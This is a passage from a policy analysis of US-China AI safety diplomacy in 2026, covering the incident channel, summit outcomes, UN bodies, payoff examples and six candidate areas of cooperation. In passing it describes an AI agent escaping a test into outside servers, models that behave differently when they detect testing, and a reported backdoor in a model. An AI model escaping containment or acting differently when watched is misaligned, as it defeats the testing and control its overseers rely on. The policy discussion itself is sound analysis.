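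The officials met in the United States shortly before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. China's commerce ministry called the talks the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). They were the first only within those consultations, since the Geneva meeting had taken place more than two years earlier.

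Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, whereas the new dialogue began in the eighth round of negotiations that also covered tariffs and investment. Those negotiations are held often and have senior officials' support, so AI is less likely to be forgotten. But a dispute over chips or soybeans could now interrupt the AI talks too.

### The Washington summit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. The governments published separate lists of results. In Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), AI is the seventh of eight items, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the arrival of two giant pandas at the Atlanta zoo. The item contains three commitments:

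- The countries will establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI.
- The next exchange will take place in November 2026.
- They will establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

The White House reported the same three commitments. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) gives the White House's account of the dialogue and the November date, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) confirms that both governments announced the incident channel. The commitments are therefore well established, but they only commit the two governments to talk.

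The American and Chinese readouts use different names for the technology. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026). The Chinese list contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so an American statement that the presidents discussed "super intelligence" doesn't mean they discussed machines far more capable than any human.

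Neither leader agreed to limit any model. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### The incident channel

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the countries had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. He said one purpose of the wider dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

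China could mistake an accident in an American AI test for an attack by the American government. For example, an American company's AI agent might escape from a test and get into a Chinese power company's computers, and Chinese officials might trace the intrusion to the United States. If Washington quickly explains what happened and which systems the agent entered, the Chinese side can repair the damage and is less likely to retaliate. This scenario is no longer far-fetched, since OpenAI models got into Hugging Face's servers during a test in July.

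For such a warning to work, the company must first notice the escape and tell its own government. The government must decide that the incident is serious enough to report, and must reach someone in the other capital who can act on the message. The other side must then believe it, even though a government that had launched an attack could send the same message as an excuse.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They have not publicly defined "incident" either. The Chinese text covers "AI incidents" in general, while Bessent spoke of serious ones. Neither description clearly requires anyone to report a near miss that a laboratory contained, though the other country might learn a good deal from it.

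Another weakness is that China's rules don't require companies to report when an unreleased model escapes its developer's control, so officials in Beijing may have no warning to pass on to other governments.

The September list also includes a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The two governments might use that arrangement instead for an accident with a military AI system. The list includes no explanation of how the two arrangements would work together, and it may be unclear in the first few hours whether an intrusion by an unknown agent is civilian or military.

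### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent expected the November meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. He wanted the two countries to exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgement in command. This was the most concrete safety agenda either government had publicly described. China is equipped to take part, since CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory already test models.

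The dialogue has met at least once, in September. It is unclear whether the officials have held the exchange they promised for November, which was still due on 17 November. Trump and Xi talked about AI when they met two days later, but a conversation between presidents is a poor substitute for a working session on test methods. There seem to be no public reports of a separate session by early December.

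Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of economies around the Pacific. Trump publicly opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called on the two countries to deal with its security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions still leave some room for a bilateral agreement, because Trump objected to global regulation and had already accepted a dialogue with China alone.

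The main new result concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is much broader than the 2024 commitment, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It may also be weaker, because a person can be "involved" without having control, as when an officer takes one minute to approve a list of 200 targets chosen by software.

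Bessent was summarising the talks on television, so his account is less reliable evidence than a statement both governments had published. The exact Chinese wording would matter a great deal. Even if both armed forces accepted the principle, they would still need to decide whether it covers defensive systems that have to fire within seconds.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The site is a news aggregator, and the phrase doesn't identify any guardrail, so this is weak evidence of a new commitment. The article also reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export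 controls remained unresolved.

The APEC leaders also issued a declaration (APEC, 2026) and a "Shenzhen Outlook" on building an Asia-Pacific community, published in Chinese as *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (People's Daily Online, 2026). APEC works by consensus and voluntary commitments, so neither text can force a member to regulate its developers. A year earlier, in Gyeongju, South Korea, China and the United States had both supported an APEC initiative on AI for 2026 to 2030, which mainly concerns helping economies adopt the technology.

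### The United Nations and China's own organisation

China also works through bodies in which most countries have a voice, and it has repeatedly called the United Nations the main channel for governing AI. Poorer countries have more influence there than at summits organised by rich ones, which suits China because it can expect many poorer countries to support its position on access to technology.

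The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the March resolution, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China co-sponsored it. China led the July resolution, on helping developing countries build their ability to use AI, and the United States co-sponsored it. This was a rare exchange of support at a time when the Geneva talks were producing nothing. However, both resolutions exclude military AI, and neither is binding.

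In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and can warn governments about dangers, but don't prescribe policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. China supported both bodies, but neither can order inspections.

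The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose binding duties on every country. China and the United States can each veto its resolutions, so it could act on AI only if both agreed or abstained. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed its members on the risks of AI on 23 September 2026, the day Xi's visit to the United States began.

China set out its own programme in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan's 13 points include computing infrastructure, open-source communities, data, energy use and standards. The point on safety calls for risk assessments, a widely accepted safety framework, a system for testing models, information sharing about threats, and emergency response. The plan is much more practical than the 2023 initiative, but it has the same legal weight because no other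 government signed it and it sets no deadlines.

On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China described it as a way to share AI's benefits, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and standards. The organisation would promote cooperation, but the proposal gave it no power to inspect laboratories, license models or punish members. It had little in common with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what countries do with nuclear material.

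China launched the organisation in July 2026. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at that month's World AI Conference. Such countries are the most likely members of the organisation, but the 28 partnerships are not a count of its members. The US seems very unlikely to join while Trump opposes global rules on AI.

Even without the United States, the organisation could do useful work on safety. Many countries will run Chinese models but have no one who can test them, and the organisation could train testers or circulate warnings about a faulty model. It couldn't set limits on the most powerful systems, because many of their developers are American. Five months after the launch, it is too early to know whether members will put much effort into safety or mostly seek cheap models, training and computing power.

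### Britain and France

Britain has kept up a smaller official relationship with China on AI. It invited China to the Bletchley summit over the objections of some British politicians, and the two governments held a dialogue on AI in 2025. The dialogue is not known to have created any obligation to share test results or report incidents.

Britain has some advantages over the United States in discussing AI safety with China. It isn't competing with China for first place in AI, and its AI Security Institute has officials who can discuss test methods in detail. The institute didn't need a diplomatic agreement to test Chinese open-weight models. But Britain would need China's cooperation to learn about Chinese companies' unreleased models, and there is no public sign that China has given it access.

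France and China issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance in May 2024, when Xi visited Paris. They promised to work together on AI risks and to support the summit France held later. Like the dialogue with Britain, the declaration imposed no obligations on developers.

The table sorts the main outcomes by the kind of commitment they contain. An "obligation" here means a specific duty to test, limit or report on AI models.

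| Kind | Outcome | Who agreed | What they committed to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | China alone | General principles | China still cites it |
| Declaration | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Studying shared risks and meeting again | Led to further summits and a scientific report |
| Declaration | Two UN resolutions, 2024 | General Assembly, without a vote | Cooperation on civilian AI | Not binding |
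| Declaration | Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | China and the US | Human control of the decision to use them | No known verification |
| Declaration | Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | China alone | A programme in 13 points | No deadlines |
| Declaration | Humans in military decisions, 2026 | China and the US, according to Bessent | Human involvement when AI is used | No known joint text |
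| Channel | Geneva talks, 2024 | China and the US | Exchanging views | Met once, then lapsed |
| Channel | UK–China dialogue, 2025 | China and Britain | Exchanging views | No known joint measures |
| Channel | China–US AI Dialogue, 2026 | China and the US | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | Met in September; November session unconfirmed |
| Channel | Incident channel, 2026 | China and the US | Communicating about AI incidents | Agreed; procedures not public |
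| Channel | World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | China and partner countries | Cooperation on development and governance | Launched in July |
| Obligation | None known | None | None | None |

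## Can rival states cooperate on AI safety, and on what?

Rival states can cooperate most easily on safety measures that each would want to take anyway. Measures that benefit a state only if its rival also takes them are much harder to agree on.

Two countries, A and B, are competing to build more powerful AI. Each can test its own models for the ability to help people make biological weapons. A country that tests loses 2 points but gains 5 by preventing disasters at home. Its rival gains 3, because diseases cross borders. Each country can also stop training more powerful models for a year. If both pause, each gains 4 from the lower risk. If only one pauses, it falls behind and loses 5, while the other gains 7. The table shows A's total points.

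| A's decision | If B takes the same measure | If B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 6 | 3 |
| Don't test | 3 | 0 |
| Pause | 4 | −5 |
| Don't pause | 7 | 0 |

State A gains 3 points by testing, whatever state B does, so it does not need to trust B or check on it. The pause is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and score 0, although each would have scored 4 if both had paused.

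Inspectors could solve the problem without catching every violation. Suppose a country caught training in secret gains nothing, because its rival resumes training at once. If inspectors catch cheating with probability p, cheating is worth 7 × (1 − p) points on average. That is less than the 4 points from an honest pause whenever p is above 3/7, or about 43%. Much of the disagreement about real cooperation is over which measures resemble the test, which resemble the pause, and whether anyone can change the payoffs.

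### Safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes starting with measures like the test. Under its "AI safety in parallel" approach, each country reduces the dangers of its own models for the sake of its own security, and the two exchange information that helps both do this better. The approach doesn't require binding agreements, though they would be a bonus.

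The exchange doesn't depend on trust. Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but Sheehan argues that a technical conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. Without such information, each government will assume that its rival has abandoned safety to win the race.

Information could also make the fear worse. An American delegation would not be reassured to learn how few Chinese developers had tested for loss of control. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

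### The case for maximum pressure

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire supports talks but expects little from them until America's lead is much larger. McGuire, who ran policy on AI and China in Joe Biden's National Security Council, thinks China mainly worries about falling further behind the United States and treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. It also distrusts arms control, which some of its military strategists describe as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

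McGuire would therefore limit the talks to safety and tighten chip controls at the same time. By McGuire's estimate, China was then about eight months behind the United States and would produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year. Closing loopholes in the controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. Chinese leaders might then feel threatened enough by American AI to accept limits on both countries and to fear being caught cheating. McGuire argues that the alternatives are to let China catch up and hope for the best, or to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of that crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

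McGuire's evidence includes the 2024 Geneva meeting, to which, by this account, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chips. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies on both sides, instead attributes the channel's collapse mainly to its reliance on generalists. McGuire also writes that Beijing had long wanted such a dialogue, but Julian Gewirtz, the council's former senior director for China, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the idea the "cold shoulder" and the Americans had to push for it. Gewirtz's account is hard to reconcile with the claim that Beijing saw the talks as a way to get better chips.

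In the example, tighter controls would reduce the 7 points a side can gain by cheating. If China could gain only 3 points by training in secret, it would prefer an honest pause even without inspectors. But a larger lead would give the United States more to lose by pausing, and McGuire says little about why it would then accept limits. The lead has also been shrinking. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from October that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year. McGuire could fairly reply that the loopholes were still open during that time.

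### The case for binding limits

People who want binding limits think measures like the test leave the main danger in place. Sheehan concedes that even the world's leading AI scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it becomes more powerful. If that is so, a test can show that a model is dangerous without showing how to make the next one safe. A country that tests carefully could also still suffer a disaster caused by its rival's model.

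This changes the numbers in the example. If both countries expected to lose 20 points each in an unrestrained race, instead of 0, a joint pause would leave each 24 points better off instead of 4. A government that thought its own secret training could cause the disaster would also have no reason to cheat. The case for limits therefore depends heavily on how dangerous leaders think the race is, and there is mixed evidence about what Chinese leaders believe.

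MIRI goes furthest and wants all work on superintelligence to stop. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted American officials to bring up the pacing of frontier AI development at the September talks. It argued that important groups might not take up the idea until at least one of the two governments treated it as possible. Like Sheehan, it thinks cooperation requires mutual self-interest, not trust. But self-interest supports a pause only if each side can tell whether the other has paused.

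### Chips as a bargaining matter

Chinese experts object to McGuire's recommendation to combine safety talks with technological containment. Tsinghua CISS points out that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and warns that retaliation by both sides could undermine the dialogue. Its example from the Chinese side is Alibaba, which banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a national database of software flaws reported what it called a backdoor in the model.

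Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, is more suspicious. In East View Press' *AI for Good*, Li argues that some Americans present Chinese AI as a security threat to justify containment. Anyone who believes this may hear an American warning about dangerous models as an argument for more chip controls.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening its controls on chip exports in return for a safety pact with China, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the same article, doesn't propose such a deal but thinks denying China technology will make technical talks on safety harder.

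Sheehan would walk away from talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety testing for chips, because a government that tests its models as a reluctant concession will do it badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would also keep export controls out of the talks. A practical problem with the trade is that China would have the chips once America delivered them, but the testing would have to continue for years.

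Chips may also be a weaker bargaining tool than they were. AsiaOne reports that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in November was Nvidia's H200, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese orders were scarce. Gewirtz had noted in May that Beijing was preventing its own AI companies from buying the foreign chips they wanted because it feared giving Washington leverage.

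American policy is now fairly close to McGuire's advice. On 16 November the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later Xi still told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). So tighter controls did not immediately end China's interest in talking. Whether China sends technical experts to the next session, and what it allows them to discuss, will be more informative.

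### Six things the countries could do

The table sets out six candidates for cooperation, roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Measure | What it requires | What it might leak | What Chinese officials could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | A shared definition, and companies that tell their own government | How a model escaped and what it got into | An emergency plan that covers AI, but few reports from inside laboratories |
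| Hotline | Technical staff who answer quickly and can reach decision-makers | Very little | Regulators who know the models and have access to senior leaders |
| Sharing test methods | Experts with permission to speak | Clues about how to build the ability being tested | Long experience of testing before release, mostly for content |
| Recognising each other's evaluations | Common tests, and access to models | Weaknesses of closed models | Test accounts with filters off, but no routine test for weapons or loss of control |
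| Keeping models from non-state groups | Secure servers, checks on customers and a policy on open weights | Gaps in a laboratory's security | Identity checks, and perhaps export licences |
| Verified limits | Knowledge of what is running in data centres | Training methods and chip stocks | Very little, since filing starts near release |

#### Incidents and hotlines

A country that quickly reports its own accident may avoid retaliation for an attack it didn't intend. Reporting an incident is therefore more like the test than the pause, at least if the incident has already crossed a border. A country that reports a near miss inside a laboratory reveals a weakness and gets less in return. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested in October that the two sides begin with "selective sharing", including talks about incidents that are already public. Those talks would leak almost nothing,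 and officials could learn how their counterparts describe and rank such events.

Hotlines between China and the United States have a poor record. The two countries announced a secure link between their presidents in April 1998 and agreed on a military one in February 2008, according to the defence publication War on the Rocks. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the presidential link went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the military link require 48 hours' notice.

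That would be useless in some AI emergencies. A hotline proposal in Lawfare describes one in which a third country's AI system starts accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China and the United States might have only minutes to act together.

Karson and Koh, whose post previews research at the think tank IAPS, want a channel designed to avoid the old failures. Civilian agencies would run it, because governments tend to cut military contacts first in a quarrel. It would be voluntary and carry only technical facts about malfunctions, thefts, misuse and loss of control. Governments would use other channels to discuss attacks that a state had clearly carried out. Officials would also use the new channel regularly when nothing was wrong. That could matter more than the other rules, because someone who has received 20 accurate notices has some basis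 for judging the next one.

It is not yet public who will answer the channel agreed in September. For the American side, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main tester of frontier models. China could pair its foreign ministry with the CAC, or let the CAC lead. China's 2025 national emergency plan already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so Chinese officials would not have to design a response from scratch.

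#### Test methods and each other's results

Sharing a test for a dangerous ability is risky because anyone who knows how to measure the ability has a clearer idea of how to produce it. Sheehan's rule is to compare the gains in safety and capability. A technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable is worth sharing even with an adversary. If B in the example would not test without A's help, A gains 3 points once B starts testing, so helping is worthwhile if the leaked knowledge sets A back by less than 3 points.

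By this standard, tests for loss of control are a good place to start. At Brookings, Sheehan proposed discussing models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and how to build test environments that contain a model. Better containment does little to make a model more powerful. TC260 describes both problems in its latest framework, so Chinese officials could hardly dismiss them as an American invention.

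Cooperation on cyberattacks is harder. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The threshold is secret because it could reveal what American agencies can do, so American officials can't easily explain the test to China. They are also wary of helping a country they accuse of hacking American infrastructure.

Cooperation may be easier on biological and nuclear dangers, according to the Asia Society, since neither government wants to help third parties get such weapons. The US Department of Energy has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The department and Anthropic also developed classifiers as safeguards, and other American developers can learn the method through an industry forum. Secret testing can evidently produce a safeguard that people outside the programme can use, though giving it to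 Chinese laboratories would be a much bigger step.

At first, China would contribute administrative experience. In May, Sheehan judged that Chinese laboratories' tests for frontier risks were far behind American ones. Several Chinese developers have since done more testing, but they are still fairly new to it. The CAC, however, has already put more than 1,200 services through its filing process. American officials have only begun to review models before release, under the June order, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access. They could learn from Chinese officials how to handle a long queue of applications, when an updated model needs a new review, and how to revise standards as models change. Sheehan thinks the United States should study China's filing system without copying the censorship it serves.

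Mutual recognition would go further, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory has suggested exploring it. But an American official can learn almost nothing from a Chinese filing number about whether a model can help make a pathogen. Evaluators would need the same tests and access to the same models. Foreigners can already download China's open-weight models, while many leading American models are closed. The Asia Society notes that Chinese researchers consider access essential for a serious assessment, and that people in Washington can easily take this as a request for sensitive technology. The two countries could begin by testing the same open-weight model and explaining any difference in their results. This would leak little, because anyone can already download the model.

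#### Keeping models from criminals and terrorists

McGuire accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, and Bessent made preventing this the purpose of the talks he announced in May. But the two countries may not fear it equally. Sheehan has suggested, as a "half-baked" idea, that Chinese experts have been more sceptical about AI-made weapons because China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists than the United States does. Gewirtz disagreed. He thinks the Communist Party plans obsessively for the worst case, and that its officials were less worried because they doubted AI added much to what attackers could already do. If he is right, good evidence about models' abilities could change those officials' minds.

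The weakest participant limits how well this kind of cooperation works. If one country guards a dangerous model and the other lets anyone download a similar one, criminals will use the download. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep policy on open-source models off the agenda so that the talks stay modest. That might help keep the talks going, but it would also exclude much of this subject from them.

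China has some relevant tools, such as identity checks on users and the simplified licence in its draft export controls. The two governments could also exchange general advice on protecting closed models from theft, but a detailed account of a laboratory's defences would help attackers break in. Singer (2026) adds that some of the most useful protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, do not involve AI models and need every country to take part.

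#### Limits that someone can check

McGuire thinks any agreement to limit AI would be impossible to verify. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at Brookings that arms control was unsuitable as a framework because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

Governments can find very large data centres in satellite images, but the images don't show what the chips are doing. Inspectors would have to find that out without seeing a company's training methods. They would also have to look outside China, because Chinese developers have trained leading models on foreign chips through partners abroad. China and the United States would also need to agree on which models are too dangerous to train, but the United States keeps its threshold for cyber abilities secret.

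Inspectors might still be able to catch enough cheats to make an agreement work. In the example they needed to catch fewer than half. Nobody knows what the real figure would be or how close current methods could get to it, which is a good reason to fund research on verification before anyone negotiates a limit. Chinese regulators can contribute little to verification because they don't regularly see what companies train for internal use. In any case, an agreement is politically impossible for now because Trump opposes global rules on AI.

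### What the unofficial channels have produced

Scientists have agreed on much more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers, who issued joint statements at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua University, signed statements on red lines for AI. Under these red lines, AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help make weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers.

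Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, describes three proposals from a later statement. Countries would prepare for emergencies together, with a minimum set of safety measures and a way to convene their safety authorities. They would also adopt a framework for stopping work on models that reach certain levels of risk, and fund independent research on safety and verification. Singer considers the proposals practical and unlikely to strengthen China's military or reveal what Western models can do. This assessment is convincing for emergency planning and research, but the framework for stopping work is effectively a binding limit and would face the problems McGuire and Lewis describe.

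The dialogues' first proposal has come closest to government policy, through the incident channel agreed in 2026. That agreement can't simply be credited to the scientists, because several research groups had proposed something similar and the summer's break-ins made the need obvious.

Chinese scientists have also worked on the *International AI Safety Report*. Zeng Yi represented China on its expert panel, and Yao and Zhang Yaqin were senior advisers to the first full edition in January 2025. The report gives officials in both countries a common account of the evidence, including where experts disagree, but it doesn't recommend policies.

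Track II dialogues, in which scholars and former officials talk without negotiating for their governments, are harder to assess because participants usually keep them private. One exception is a dialogue on economics whose October 2025 conclusions were released by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). The Chinese and American participants agreed that tariffs and export controls were doing harm and that both governments should reduce uncertainty for companies. The United States has since tightened its controls on AI chips.

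The Asia Society calls Concordia AI the most active Track II link between Chinese and American AI safety researchers. It also finds that American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at conferences both attended. The same few Chinese experts, including Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, recur across the statements, the scientific report and CnAISDA. They have influence in Beijing but no authority to negotiate, and agreement among them is weak evidence of what the security ministry or the army would accept. Chan similarly argued at Brookings that Chinese participants need a "green light from the top".

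### Who could carry out an agreement?

The Asia Society sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, meaning that the people who know how to test models are mostly not the ones who can give orders.

CAISI has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but it can't block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. Bessent, who leads the dialogue, has a small staff at the Treasury, which has little experience with AI. The cyber director's office and the National Security Agency are competing for control of testing.

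In China, the foreign ministry can negotiate principles but lacks the rank, money and technical staff to direct other agencies. The commerce ministry takes part in the trade negotiations that included September's AI talks, but it can't give orders to the army or the security services. The CAC has the best combination of technical knowledge and political access. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission above it, so the CAC's warnings about AI can reach the top leaders quickly. But the CAC's main job is still to control information, and CnAISDA doesn't test models itself.

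Some forms of cooperation on AI safety require more from governments than others. A hotline needs only two people with telephones and clear instructions. To exchange test methods, each government has to choose its experts and decide what they may say, which could take months in Washington or Beijing. Verified limits on AI training would need agencies that could enter a company's data centre and order it to stop a training run, and neither the United States nor China has given that power to a body that specialises in frontier AI.

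Secrecy makes the gap wider, because the officials with the best information are often the least free to share it. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials defended the renewed talks in July partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument to make to American sceptics, but it also gives Chinese security officials a reason to send diplomats who know very little.
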